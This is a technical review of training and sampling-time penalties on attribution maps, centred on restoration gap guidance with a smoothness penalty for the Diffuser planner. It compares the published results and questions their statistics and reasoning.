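Some shortcuts don't sit in a fixed place. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, coloured each digit class differently in training and inverted the colours for testing. Every pixel of a digit then carries both its colour, which misleads, and its position, which helps identify the shape. They used contextual decomposition, an attribution method that splits the output into β, the part due to a chosen group of inputs, and γ, everything else. It calculates both parts layer by layer during the forward pass. Their penalty is

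λ Σ_i Σ_S ‖β(x_{i,S}) − target_{i,S}‖₁,

where S runs over the chosen groups. By setting the target for single pixels to zero, they pushed the network towards using pixels in combination, which is where the shape is. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%. The penalty of Ross and colleagues stayed at 0.2%, and another gradient-based one reached 10%, which is chance. So the method removed part of the reliance on colour, and most of the test digits were still wrong.

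The target importance need not be zero. On data about reoffending, Rieger and colleagues trained a network to give race more importance, so that it would learn how race is related to the other variables. The share of Black defendants wrongly rated as high-risk fell from 47% to 39%, and the share of white defendants fell from 22% to 20%. Hiding race from the network lowered the share for Black defendants only to 44%.

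On a more realistic problem the gains were small. In a collection of skin photographs, about half the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancerous ones do. Penalising the network's reliance on the patches raised its F1 score on images without patches from 0.56 to 0.61. The F1 score combines the share of cancers the network finds with the share of lesions it flags that are cancerous. Leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.59. The gradient penalty lowered the score to 0.46, although memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches for it and to search fewer settings.

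*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) includes a comparison with a penalty on Grad-CAM maps, and the ranking comes out differently:

| Test accuracy | Digits with decoys | Clothing images with decoys | Skin images without patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Gradient saliency penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
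| Contextual decomposition penalty | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |

Without decoys, the network scored 98.8% on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing. The simplest map therefore gave the best penalty, and the Grad-CAM penalty recovered only about two thirds of the accuracy lost on clothing, plausibly because Grad-CAM's coarse map can't separate a small corner square from the pixels next to it. No penalty made much difference on the skin images, which suggests that results on planted decoys are a poor guide to shortcuts that arise naturally.

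### Smoothing the map

Marking inputs requires someone to know which ones are misleading. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, wanted to penalise the overall shape of a map instead, and wrote the general form, task loss plus λ·Ω(Φ), in which Ω can be any differentiable function of the scores. They call such a penalty an attribution prior. For images they used total variation, summed over horizontal and vertical neighbours:

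Ω = Σ_{i,j} |φ_{i+1,j} − φ_{i,j}| + |φ_{i,j+1} − φ_{i,j}|,

where φ_{i,j} is the score of the pixel at position (i, j). This is the closest relative of the penalty that Lee and colleagues put on Diffuser's plans, except that Erion and colleagues used it to change the weights.

Their map uses expected gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients. The method draws a random training example x′ as the baseline, picks a random point on the straight line between x′ and the input x, and multiplies the gradient at that point by x − x′. The attribution is the average over many draws. This avoids having to choose a single baseline, and one draw per example was enough during training because training already averages over many examples.

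On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the penalty produced visibly smoother maps. It also made the network more robust to random noise in the test images. At high noise levels, it was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary network. Penalising the total variation of plain gradients didn't have this effect. However, the penalty reduced accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. Erion and colleagues had chosen the λ that gave the smoothest maps while keeping accuracy within 10% of the original. With a limit of 1%, the gain in robustness was modest.

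Inputs other than pixels can also count as neighbours. When predicting how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, Erion and colleagues penalised differences between the scores of genes that work together, as recorded in a network of gene interactions, and predictions improved significantly. The improvement disappeared when they replaced the real interactions with random ones as a control, so it came from the knowledge in the penalty and not just from adding a constraint. The steps of a plan have an obvious order in time, but their importance need not vary smoothly from one step to the next, as the example of a single wall crossing showed.

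### Keeping the map stable

A map that changes completely when the image changes imperceptibly is hard to trust. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, penalise the largest such change they can find:

loss(x) + λ · max over x′ near x of ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁.

IG(x, x′) uses Integrated Gradients to divide the change in loss between x and a slightly altered x′ among the pixels. The penalty sums the absolute values of the pixels' contributions, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. With a plain sum and λ set to 1, the formula reduces to ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on the nearby version of each image that has the highest loss.

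Each training step first holds the weights fixed and changes the image to make the penalty as large as possible. It then holds the altered image fixed and changes the weights to make the penalty smaller. Changing the image is the same operation as a sampling-time penalty with the sign reversed, but training discards the altered image and keeps only the new weights.

Chen and colleagues attacked the maps of flower photographs without changing the predictions. For an ordinary network, 8% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000 after the attack. The penalty raised this to 65%, while accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 85.3%. But adversarial training, which doesn't penalise the map, reached 56%. The penalty mattered more on images of clothing, where the overlap of the top 100 pixels was 39% for the ordinary network, 46% with adversarial training, and 59% or 72% with two versions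 of the penalty.

Chen and colleagues point out that a stable map isn't necessarily correct. They also found that training had not really minimised their attribution penalty. On handwritten digits, the task loss ended near 1, while the attribution penalty stayed between 10 and 20.

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) have a related aim in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, but their method does not differentiate an explanation map. It samples points around each training input, fits a linear formula to the network's outputs there, and penalises the squared error of the fit. This makes the network easier to describe with a simple local formula, but does not constrain what that formula contains. On tabular data such as house prices, their main measures of explanation quality improved by at least 25%, usually with no loss of accuracy.

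Plumb and colleagues distinguish their goal of improving explanations from Ross and colleagues' goal of changing what explanations contain. Plumb's method would be hard to apply to a plan. The fit needs at least as many sampled points as inputs, so every large-maze plan would require at least 2,304 extra evaluations of the network. They also offer a version that needs less computation because it varies one randomly chosen input at a time, but it improves the explanations less.

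### Masking inputs with low gradients

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, use the map only to decide which inputs to hide. At each training step they compute gradient saliency, replace the k inputs with the lowest gradients by random values, and run the network on the masked input x̃ as well as the original. The loss is

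task loss + λ · D_KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of predicted probabilities differ. If the network can give the same answer without the hidden inputs, it has little reason to react to them, so their gradients should shrink towards zero.

The maps became sparser, with most of the remaining high scores on the object rather than the background. Ismail and colleagues also removed pixels from handwritten digits in order of their scores. Accuracy fell faster for the network with the new training, which indicates that its highest-scoring pixels had more influence on its predictions. This held for every gradient-based attribution method they tried, including DeepLIFT. On time series, the maps identified the informative steps more accurately.

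The method needs no annotations, but it cannot detect a misleading input. The grey square in Decoy MNIST would have a high gradient, so the procedure would leave it in place and hide parts of the digit instead. Training this way may make it clearer which inputs a network already relies on, without making that reliance more sensible.

*CHALLENGER* (Tomani and Cremers, 2022) goes further in changing the inputs. It uses a map to find the pixels with the most positive or negative relevance, lowers those pixels in a quarter of each training batch, raises them in another quarter, and trains with the ordinary loss. With 30 training images of digits, accuracy reached 71%, an improvement of more than half. The method alters images only during training, so its lasting result is a new set of weights.

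### What second derivatives cost

Gradient descent uses the gradient of the penalty, so if the saliency map itself consists of gradients, training requires a gradient of a gradient. Ordinary training runs the network forward and then backward once to find how the loss depends on the weights. With a penalty on such a map, the first backward pass produces the map, and a second must go back through both that pass and the forward pass. Rieger and colleagues say that this more than doubles the memory needed, even for the simplest gradient-based map. Contextual decomposition calculates its scores during the forward pass, so one ordinary backward pass is enough.

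More elaborate maps multiply the computation needed. Integrated Gradients usually needs between 20 and 300 gradients per input, and Erion and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with it took up to 30 times as long as normal. Expected gradients with a single draw adds one gradient calculation per training step. Rieger and colleagues found expected gradients too slow and memory-intensive to test on the skin photographs. Erion and colleagues attribute this to errors in Rieger and colleagues' implementation, and report that expected gradients often trains faster than contextual decomposition.

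Masking doesn't differentiate the map, but it still slows training because every batch goes through the network twice and needs an additional gradient to choose the masks. In Ismail and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example, training time rose from about 47 minutes (118 passes over the data at 24 seconds each) to 155 minutes (124 passes at 75 seconds each), and memory use doubled.

Second derivatives can also be unreliable. Chen and colleagues saw training become less stable as their networks got deeper, and suspect this is one reason their penalty stayed so large.

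A sampling-time penalty on Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT has the same nested structure, since it has to differentiate the map with respect to the plan. It doesn't need gradients for the weights, which saves some computation, but it repeats the differentiation at every denoising step where it acts, for every new plan, whereas a training penalty adds computation only during training.

### Stable maps without a penalty

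Mehrpanah and colleagues asked whether an explicit penalty is necessary when the only aim is a stable map. Their alternative is a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger.

For a single weight θ with a loss of ½cθ², where c is the curvature, a step with learning rate η takes θ to (1 − ηc)θ. This brings θ closer to the minimum only if c is below 2/η. Above that limit, each step takes θ further away. Training can therefore settle in a minimum with a curvature of up to 20 when η = 0.1, but only up to 5 when η = 0.4, so large steps favour flat minima. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine a result of this kind with a known bound that links sensitivity to the weights with sensitivity to the inputs. The link is plausible because a network multiplies its inputs by its weights. They conclude that a higher learning rate should, on average, make the network less curved as a function of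 its input, so that its gradients change less between similar images. The argument assumes training close to convergence and may not hold for optimisers that adapt their step sizes.

They compared seven ways of training on a ten-class set of photographs. The explicit penalty was the squared gradient of the log-probability, much like that of Ross and colleagues with every input marked. To measure stability, they searched for the small change in an image that turned its map the furthest, and scored the turn from 0 (no change) to about 2 (a complete reversal). They also tried random changes. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the results were:

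| | Standard training | Explicit penalty | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 84% | 83% |
| Training time | 1× | about 4× | about 1× |
| Gradient saliency, worst change | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM, worst change | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| DeepLIFT, worst change | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM, random change | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| DeepLIFT, random change | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

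Against deliberate attacks, the high learning rate worked as well as the penalty and took about a quarter of the computation. Neither method reduced accuracy, whereas the smoothness penalty did on CIFAR-10. Under random changes, DeepLIFT's maps became more stable, but Grad-CAM's average got slightly worse with both methods, from a very low starting point and with a large spread between images. Random variation is more common than attacks in most planning problems, so the benefit for Grad-CAM there is uncertain.

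Another of the seven methods replaced the ReLUs of the trained ResNet-50 with a smoother function. The network's maps then hardly changed under attack, scoring 0.00 for most attribution methods. But its accuracy was 10%, which is chance for ten classes, so stability alone is a poor target.

A high learning rate also has limits as a substitute. If it is too high, training diverges, and the transformer in the study needed a lower rate for its final layer. It is a single setting, so it can't be used to make a network ignore a grey square or spread its scores evenly over time. It works through the weights, so it has no counterpart while a plan is forming. It could still be useful for training a network such as the gap predictor, whose maps a sampling-time penalty has to differentiate, but Mehrpanah and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

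## A smoothness penalty on a diffusion planner's feasibility estimate

Lee and colleagues first developed a way to measure infeasibility, then a network that predicts this measurement and supplies a gradient to guide the planner. Finally, they added a smoothness penalty on an attribution map of infeasibility to correct the network's guidance.

### The restoration gap

Their measure comes from a simple test: add noise to a finished plan, let Diffuser remove it again, and see how far the result is from the original. They expected a feasible plan to come back nearly unchanged, because Diffuser can build it from movements that occur in the recordings. A plan that runs through a wall resembles nothing in the recordings, so the denoiser should turn it into something else. The restoration gap of a plan τ is

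gap(τ) = E[‖τ − restore(τ + σε)‖₂],

where ε is random noise, σ is its size, and "restore" means running the denoiser from that noise level down to zero. The distance ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two tables, and E is the average over draws of the noise. If three draws gave distances of 2, 3 and 7, the estimated gap would be 4. Lee and colleagues used 10 draws per plan in the mazes, 64 for the simulated walking and running robots, and 5 for block stacking.

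They set the noise level to 0.9, on a scale where 0 leaves the plan intact and 1 leaves only noise. They also tried 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Plans with a larger gap performed worse at every level, and the relationship was strongest at 0.9.

To check the measure, Lee and colleagues sorted Diffuser's plans for the large maze by whether they crossed a wall. Plans that crossed a wall had larger gaps. The gap separated the two groups better than two general-purpose scores of how realistic a generated sample is, and better than a discriminator, a network trained to tell recorded plans from generated ones. This was the only task in which they tested the gap against an explicit definition of a faulty plan.

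They also prove that a threshold on the gap can separate sound plans from faulty ones, under an assumption about the score, which here means the gradient of the log-probability that the denoiser implies for a plan. Suppose the score has a size of at most C for every sound plan and at least C + Δ for every faulty one. If

Δ ≥ (2√d + 2√(d + 2√(−d log δ) − 2 log δ)) / σ,

where d is the number of entries in the plan, then some threshold keeps the probability of each kind of mistake below 2δ. For a large-maze plan (d = 2,304) and δ = 0.05, Δ has to be at least about 196/σ. More noise makes the condition easier to meet, and a longer plan makes it harder. But the theorem assumes that the denoiser already responds very differently to sound and faulty plans, which is most of what one would want to establish, and Lee and colleagues don't check this on real plans. The proof also treats the scores at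 different noise levels as if they added up, although scores that point in different directions could partly cancel.

A large gap means that a plan is unusual for the denoiser, but unusual plans can be feasible. For example, a wall might have openings at positions −1 and +1, with 90% of the recordings using the one at +1. If the noise is so strong that the restored plan no longer depends on the original, a plan through the common opening has an expected gap of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, a plan straight through the wall at 0 has a gap of 1, and a plan through the rare opening has an expected gap of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The plan through the rare opening has the largest gap, even though the ball could follow it. At a noise level of 0.9, some of the original plan survives, so the effect should be weaker but in the same direction.

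### The gap predictor

Computing the gap itself is too slow to do while planning. Restoring a large-maze plan from a noise level of 0.9 takes about 230 of the 256 denoising steps, so 10 draws need about 2,300 passes through the denoiser. Guidance would need a new estimate at each of the 256 steps, or nearly 600,000 passes per plan, before anyone computes a gradient. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the gap predictor, G, to estimate the gap in a single pass:

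1. Generate 500,000 plans with Diffuser, which took 30 to 50 hours on one graphics processor.
2. Compute the restoration gap of each plan.
3. Train G for 2 million steps to predict the gap from a plan and its noise level, which took another 5 to 8 hours.

The training loss, equation 20 in the paper, is the squared error

E[(gap(τᵗ) − G_ψ(τᵗ, t))²],

where ψ stands for the predictor's weights and τᵗ is a plan with noise level t. The procedure needs no new recordings and no human labels, since Diffuser generates the plans and the denoiser determines their gaps.

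The paper defines the target as the gap of the noisy plan, but the code that Lee and colleagues published computes the gaps once, from the stored plans, before training starts. This suggests that the actual target is the gap of the finished plan from which the noisy one was made. If so, G can only learn an average of the gaps of the possible finished plans. Diffuser's reward network has the same weakness.

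### Guidance with and without the penalty

Restoration gap guidance, or RGG, subtracts the predictor's gradient from the reward gradient at every denoising step:

next plan = μ + αΣ(∇J(μ) − β∇G(μ)) + noise

The symbols are those of Diffuser's own guidance, except for β, which sets how much a small gap counts relative to a high reward.

RGG+ adds the smoothness penalty:

next plan = μ + αΣ(∇J(μ) − β∇G(μ) − λ∇TV(M)) + noise

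Here M is an attribution map of G's estimate for the current plan, and TV(M) is the map's total variation. The last term appears in the paper's Equation 22 as λ∇‖∇M‖. The inner ∇ denotes the differences between neighbouring scores in the map, and the outer ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the plan. Lee and colleagues computed M with Grad-CAM for the maze and block-stacking tasks, and with DeepLIFT for the walking and running robots.

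The penalty plays no part in training the predictor. M and λ are absent from equation 20, which determines the predictor's weights ψ. They appear in equation 22, which changes only the plan. The published code fits this reading, because the commands for evaluating RGG and RGG+ load the same file of trained predictor weights.

The penalty doesn't make the gap predictor, G, easier to interpret, because G produces the same estimate and the same map for a given plan and noise level with or without it. Readers could easily think the penalty changes the predictor, since the paper describes the penalty as a method that "prevents the gap predictor from directing plans in the wrong direction".

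### The case for a smooth map

Lee and colleagues give a short argument for the penalty. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. The gap predictor makes errors.
2. Guidance can exploit those errors, and so push a plan in a bad direction.
3. A plan has a large gap because of a sequence of steps, and not because of a single one.
4. A very high score on an isolated step is therefore probably an error, so the sampler should prefer plans with smoother maps.

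The predictor makes some errors, although Lee and colleagues don't report how large they are. Like other planners that rely on learned models, this one may exploit those errors. Searching for plans with a low estimated gap finds good plans but also bad plans whose gap the network underestimates, and a more thorough search finds more of these bad plans. Lee and colleagues have some indirect evidence of this, since performance in the large maze fell when they increased the planning budget without the penalty.

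#### A plan with one wall crossing

The claim that a large gap comes from a sequence of steps is harder to accept. Consider a plan of 384 steps that is sound except that the ball passes through a thin wall between steps 200 and 201. The ball will get stuck there, and everything planned after that point is useless. Suppose Diffuser restores the plan with a detour around the wall, which moves the path by one unit at 49 time steps. The distance between the two plans is √49 = 7, and each of those 49 steps contributes equally. In this sense the gap builds up over a sequence of steps, but its cause is one impossible transition.

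A map with a single spike at the crossing would therefore explain this plan well, and the spike would not be an error.

In their 2026 paper on filtering a diffusion planner's plans, Lu and colleagues give more direct evidence that faults can be local. They shuffled the actions within a short window of recorded trajectories, so that the actions there no longer matched the movements. Their own feasibility score, which measures how badly a network predicts each next state, rose sharply inside the window and stayed normal outside it. In the mazes, a randomly chosen step inside the window scored higher than one outside it 99% of the time. This shows that a lone spike in a feasibility signal can mark a real fault, although their score is a different quantity from an attribution map of the gap predictor.

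The discriminator result lends some support to Lee and colleagues' view. They report that the discriminator focused on local transitions at the expense of the plan's overall structure, and that it was worse at recognising plans that cross walls. A good measure of feasibility may well need to cover more than one step at a time, but this doesn't imply that a fault has to extend over many steps.

#### What total variation penalises

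Even if isolated spikes were usually errors, total variation would be an odd way to find them, because it doesn't measure how narrow a peak is. The map 0, 9, 9, 9, 0 has the same total variation, 18, as the spiked map 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, because each rises by 9 once and falls by 9 once. Total variation favours a wide peak over a narrow one only if the scores have to add up to the same total, since a wide peak can then be lower. DeepLIFT scores have a fixed total for a given estimate, provided the network's layers permit it, but the Grad-CAM scores that Lee and colleagues used in the mazes do not.

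It is also unclear whether the penalty corrects the right kind of error. Exploitation leads to plans whose gap the predictor underestimates, and an underestimate need not involve a spike. A false spike is more like an overestimate, in which the predictor gives a high score to a step that is fine. Guidance might then spoil the step with an unnecessary repair. The correction should weaken the guidance at that step, but the gradient of total variation can strengthen it.

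For example, suppose a predictor takes the sizes of three jumps in the plan and estimates the gap as the sum of their squares. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives each jump a score equal to its square. For jumps of 1, 3 and 1, the estimate is 11 and the map is 1, 9, 1, which has a total variation of 16. The gradient of the estimate is 2, 6, 2 and the gradient of the total variation is −2, 12, −2. At β = 1 and λ = 3, the values Lee and colleagues used in the large maze, the combined gradient is −4, 42, −4. The table shows one step against each gradient, ignoring the denoiser and the reward.

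| | Jump 1 | Jump 2 | Jump 3 | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Guidance alone, step size 0.01 | 0.98 | 2.94 | 0.98 | 10.56 |
| Guidance with the penalty, step size 0.01 | 1.04 | 2.58 | 1.04 | 8.82 |
| Guidance alone, step size 0.07 | 0.86 | 2.58 | 0.86 | 8.14 |

The penalty makes the push on the middle jump seven times as strong and slightly enlarges the jumps beside it. If the middle jump is a real wall crossing, the stronger push improves the plan, but for a reason unrelated to errors in the predictor. If the spike is an error, the penalty makes the sampler change a sound step more than it otherwise would.

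In a trained network, the map at one step depends on the rest of the plan, so the penalty might also steer the sampler towards plans on which the predictor is more reliable. Still, the example suggests that any improvement in the maze might come from the penalty acting as stronger guidance at the worst steps. Testing this would require comparing RGG+ with RGG at several higher guidance strengths. In the mazes, Lee and colleagues fixed β at 1 and tried only two values of α, 0.05 and 0.1.

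### What the penalty added to performance

The table gives mean scores, with standard errors where Lee and colleagues report them. In block stacking, 100 means the robot arm completed the task. The other tasks use the same expert-based scale as before.

| | Diffuser | RGG | RGG+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, fixed goal | 108.6 ± 1.4 | 108.8 ± 1.4 | 109.5 ± 1.3 |
| Medium maze, fixed goal | 129.8 ± 0.7 | 131.8 ± 0.5 | 132.1 ± 0.4 |
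| Large maze, fixed goal | 123.5 ± 2.0 | 135.4 ± 1.7 | 143.9 ± 1.5 |
| Small maze, random goal | 127.9 ± 0.8 | 128.3 ± 0.8 | 128.3 ± 0.8 |
| Medium maze, random goal | 130.1 ± 0.9 | 130.0 ± 0.9 | 130.0 ± 0.9 |
| Large maze, random goal | 141.2 ± 1.6 | 148.3 ± 1.4 | 150.9 ± 1.3 |
| Walking and running, average of nine tasks | 75.3 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| Block stacking, any order | 53.3 ± 2.4 | 63.3 ± 2.7 | 65.3 ± 2.0 |
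| Block stacking, set order | 44.3 ± 3.2 | 53.0 ± 3.3 | 56.7 ± 3.1 |
| Block stacking, average | 48.8 | 58.2 | 61.0 |

Guidance by the gap predictor (RGG) produced most of the improvement over Diffuser. In the large maze with a fixed goal, RGG added 11.9 points and the penalty added another 8.5. Guidance by the alternative measures helped less. In the same maze, RGG scored 135.4, compared with 127.0 for guidance by the discriminator and 128.9 and 126.9 for guidance by the two realism scores.

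The penalty's 8.5-point gain is much larger than the noise. If the runs of the two methods are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.7² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.3, so the gain is about 3.7 standard errors. No other result in the table clearly supports the penalty. With random goals in the same maze, it added 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.9. In block stacking, it added 2.0 and 3.7 points, with standard errors of about 3.4 and 4.5. If Lee and colleagues used the same random seeds for both methods, the true uncertainty could be smaller, but they don't report paired differences.

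For the walking and running robots, the average score rose by 0.4, and the errors on the nine individual tasks imply a standard error of about 1. RGG+ scored higher than RGG on seven of the tasks and lower on two. Its largest gain was 2.4 points, on a hopping robot for which both methods had standard errors above 4. Lee and colleagues suggest that prediction is easier here because the plans are short (32 steps in all but one task) and the robot replans as it goes. That would leave fewer errors for the penalty to correct. The small and medium mazes, where plans have 128 and 256 steps, also show almost no gain.

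The scores hardly depended on which attribution method supplied the map. They measure the reward the ball collected, so they don't directly show how many wall crossings the penalty prevented.

#### The choice of λ

Lee and colleagues also varied λ in the large maze, trying 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5 while increasing the planning budget. Performance rose with λ at first, then fell at larger values. Every positive value did better than 0, so the gain in this maze doesn't depend on one particular setting. But they ran this test only on the task in which the penalty helped most.

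For the main results, the researchers chose λ by trying a few values on 10 episodes in the mazes, 15 for the robots and 10 in block stacking. They say that so few were enough because performance followed a clear trend. But a standard error of 1.5 over 1,000 runs implies that single runs in the large maze have a standard deviation of about 47 points, so an average of 10 runs has a standard error of about 15. A difference of 8.5 points between two values of λ would usually be too small to detect.

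This has little effect on the comparison in the mazes. Lee and colleagues chose among three values of λ and then reported an average over 1,000 runs, so luck in the first 10 runs can hardly have inflated the result. If anything, they may have missed a better λ. The robot results are less reliable because Lee and colleagues tuned on 15 episodes, reported averages over 15 seeds, and don't say whether these were the same runs. If they were, RGG+ had an unfair advantage over RGG, because it had an extra setting with four values to choose from.

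The chosen values of λ also differ widely between tasks. For the robots they range from 0.001 to 1, and in block stacking they are 0.3 for one task and 0.003 for the other. Part of the difference may come from the scale of the maps, since total variation grows with the size of the scores. Anyone who applies the penalty to a new task would have to search for λ again.

### Later planners without the penalty

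Two of the three researchers behind RGG+ went on to develop a different remedy. LoMAP, which Lee and Choi introduced in 2025, corrects a plan by comparing it with recordings, and needs neither a gap predictor nor an attribution map. After each guided denoising step, it does the following:

1. Estimate the finished plan from the current noisy one.
2. Find the recorded trajectories most similar to this estimate (5, 10 or 20 of them, depending on the task).
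3. Add noise to these trajectories until they match the current noise level.
4. Find the main directions in which they vary, keeping enough directions to account for 99% of the variation.
5. Project the noisy plan onto those directions, which removes whatever part of it the neighbouring recordings can't account for.

The method needs no additional training, but it has to search the recordings while planning. Lee and Choi reduce the computation by using an approximate search and projecting only in the middle and late stages of denoising. They acknowledge that staying close to the recordings may prevent the planner from finding new behaviour.

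In the large maze, LoMAP scored 151.9 ± 2.7 with a fixed goal and 154.7 ± 2.8 with random goals, compared with 143.9 and 150.9 for RGG+. A planner can therefore do at least as well there without an attribution term. The comparison is loose because Lee and Choi used plans of 256 steps in this maze, while the 2023 experiments used 384, and they copied the older scores from the earlier paper. In the medium maze, RGG+ scored slightly higher with a fixed goal, 132.1 against 131.0.

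Lee and Choi compare LoMAP only with RGG, not with the stronger RGG+. Their table also wrongly lists RGG's average over the random-goal mazes as 136.4, which is the figure for RGG+. RGG's own average was 135.5. The 2026 comparison by Lu and colleagues contains a similar error. It gives RGG's score in the large maze with a fixed goal as 148.3, which is its random-goal score, instead of 135.4. Lu and colleagues also omit RGG+, so neither paper independently tests the penalty.

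When Lee and Choi generated 100 plans for the same start and goal, RGG removed many of the wall crossings but also bunched the remaining plans into a narrower set of routes. LoMAP removed crossings and kept more of the variety. This observation comes from pictures of the plans, without a numerical measure of variety. One would expect the narrowing if feasible plans along rare routes have large restoration gaps, but Lee and Choi don't test that explanation. They also don't show whether the smoothness penalty reduces or increases the narrowing.

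RGG also gave mixed results on a harder task, in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. It raised the success rate from 2.0% to 25.3% on one version of the medium maze, but lowered it from 27.3% to 17.3% on the corresponding large maze. LoMAP improved on Diffuser in all four versions of the task.

Neither method makes plans safe. By Lee and Choi's strict count, with 10 plans per pair of start and goal, Diffuser failed on 50% of the pairs in the large maze and LoMAP on 35%. With 30 plans per pair, those rates rose to 66% and 38%. They also tried guidance with an explicit model of the walls built from spheres, which failed on 61% of the pairs with 30 plans.

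#### The restoration test without a predictor

*Refining Compositional Diffusion* (2026), by Lee and colleagues (a partly different team), reuses the idea behind the restoration gap in a method that stitches long plans together from short pieces. The method also adds noise to a plan, restores it and measures the difference, but it uses a noise level of 0.4 and a single draw, and it estimates the restored plan in one jump instead of running all the denoising steps. The test therefore takes little enough computation to run, and to differentiate, while the plan is forming. It adds one forward and one backward pass to each denoising step and doesn't require generating 500,000 plans or training a gap predictor.

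The method keeps no attribution term. Its guidance combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on disagreement between neighbouring pieces of the plan where they overlap. Like the penalty in RGG+, this penalty encourages consistency along the plan, but it compares planned states and actions rather than attribution scores.

In the giant maze, the ball reached its goal in 59% of episodes without this guidance, 95% with the reconstruction error alone, and 100% with both parts. For the four-legged robot, the figures were 56%, 79% and 89%. Lee and colleagues used the same guidance settings in all their benchmark tasks, whereas RGG+ needed a new search for λ in each task.

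They also measured how well the reconstruction error detects wall crossings, using 100 unguided plans for each of the two giant mazes. A plan that crosses a wall has a larger error than one that doesn't 76% of the time for the ball and 83% of the time for the robot. Disagreement between overlapping pieces was a better detector, at 88% and 92%. The reconstruction error therefore helps identify infeasible plans, but it ranks many pairs of plans in the wrong order. The 2023 version, which uses stronger noise and full restoration, may do better or worse.

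A proof in the 2026 paper shows that the reconstruction error, summed over all noise levels with suitable weights, limits how improbable the plan can be under the denoiser's own model. A plan with a small total error must therefore be fairly typical of what the denoiser has learned. This fits the reading of the restoration gap as a measure of how unusual a plan is. That measure tracks feasibility only to the extent that the recordings cover the feasible routes.

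In RGG, the gap predictor outputs a continuous estimate, the denoiser supplies its targets, and the guidance changes each plan directly. The paper therefore isn't quite right to describe RGG as a method that trains a classifier on additional labelled data and resamples infeasible plans. The paper doesn't discuss the smoothness penalty. The simplest explanation for its absence is that the penalty compensated for errors in a trained predictor, which the newer method no longer has.

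## Choosing between the two methods for long and short plans

Lee and colleagues chose the attribution method by plan length. They used Grad-CAM for the longer plans, which have 128, 256 or 384 steps in the mazes and 128 in block stacking. For the walking and running robots, they used DeepLIFT because the plans are shorter, with 32 steps in every task except one, where a simulated runner plans 4 steps ahead.

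Lee and colleagues say briefly that both methods are simple and quick to compute, but that DeepLIFT suits the shorter plans because Grad-CAM "compresses saliency information into a single value". They don't say what that value covers. It can hardly cover the whole plan, since a map with one score has no total variation to penalise. It could cover all the variables at one time step, or a whole stretch of time steps.

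### One value for all the variables

The runner has 17 state variables and 6 motor commands, so a 32-step plan has 736 entries and a 4-step plan has 92. DeepLIFT scores every entry, while Grad-CAM gives at most 32 scores for the longer plan and 4 for the shorter one. Losing this detail matters less for a large-maze plan, because up to 384 scores remain after Grad-CAM merges the six variables.

This reading doesn't fit all the choices, though. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM for block stacking, where each step has at least 50 variables, more than in any other task, and Grad-CAM therefore discards the most detail per step.

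It is also unclear how separate scores for each variable improve the penalty. Differences between neighbouring time steps are meaningful because time steps have a natural order, but the rows of the table have no such order. A joint angle may sit next to a velocity only because someone listed them that way, and smoothing the scores across those two rows would serve no purpose. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they compute total variation for DeepLIFT along time only.

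### One value for a stretch of steps

The second reading depends on how much the network shortens the time axis before the layer where Grad-CAM is applied. DI-engine's open-source version of a Diffuser-style network (*Source code for ding.torch_utils.network.diffusion*) has four levels by default and halves the number of positions between levels. These three halvings reduce a 384-step plan to 48 positions and a 32-step plan to 4.

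The number of levels is a setting, so some tasks may use fewer. There may also be more halvings. The gap predictor adds its own layers after the part it takes from Diffuser, and DI-engine's reward network, which also turns a plan into a single number, halves the time axis six times by default. The table shows how many positions would remain in each case.

| Plan | Steps | Two halvings | Three halvings | Six halvings |
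|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 384 | 96 | 48 | 6 |
| Medium maze | 256 | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Small maze, block stacking | 128 | 32 | 16 | 2 |
| Most walking and running tasks | 32 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Runner with the shortest plan | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Total variation sums the differences between neighbouring positions, so it has 47 terms for 48 positions, 3 for 4 positions and none for a single position. With a single position, the penalty and its gradient are zero whatever the plan looks like, and RGG+ would be the same as plain RGG. Stretching the single score back over four steps doesn't help, because it produces four equal scores.

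After the resolution is halved three times, each position covers 8 steps, regardless of the plan's length. That is about 2% of a plan in the large maze, which is precise enough to point to a wall crossing, but a quarter of a 32-step plan.

The real precision is lower because, with DI-engine's default filter sizes, a position at the end of the fourth level can draw on up to 255 steps of the plan through the convolutions alone. Steps near the middle of that window probably have the most influence, but the window covers the whole of a 32-step plan, so the four remaining scores may all measure much the same thing.

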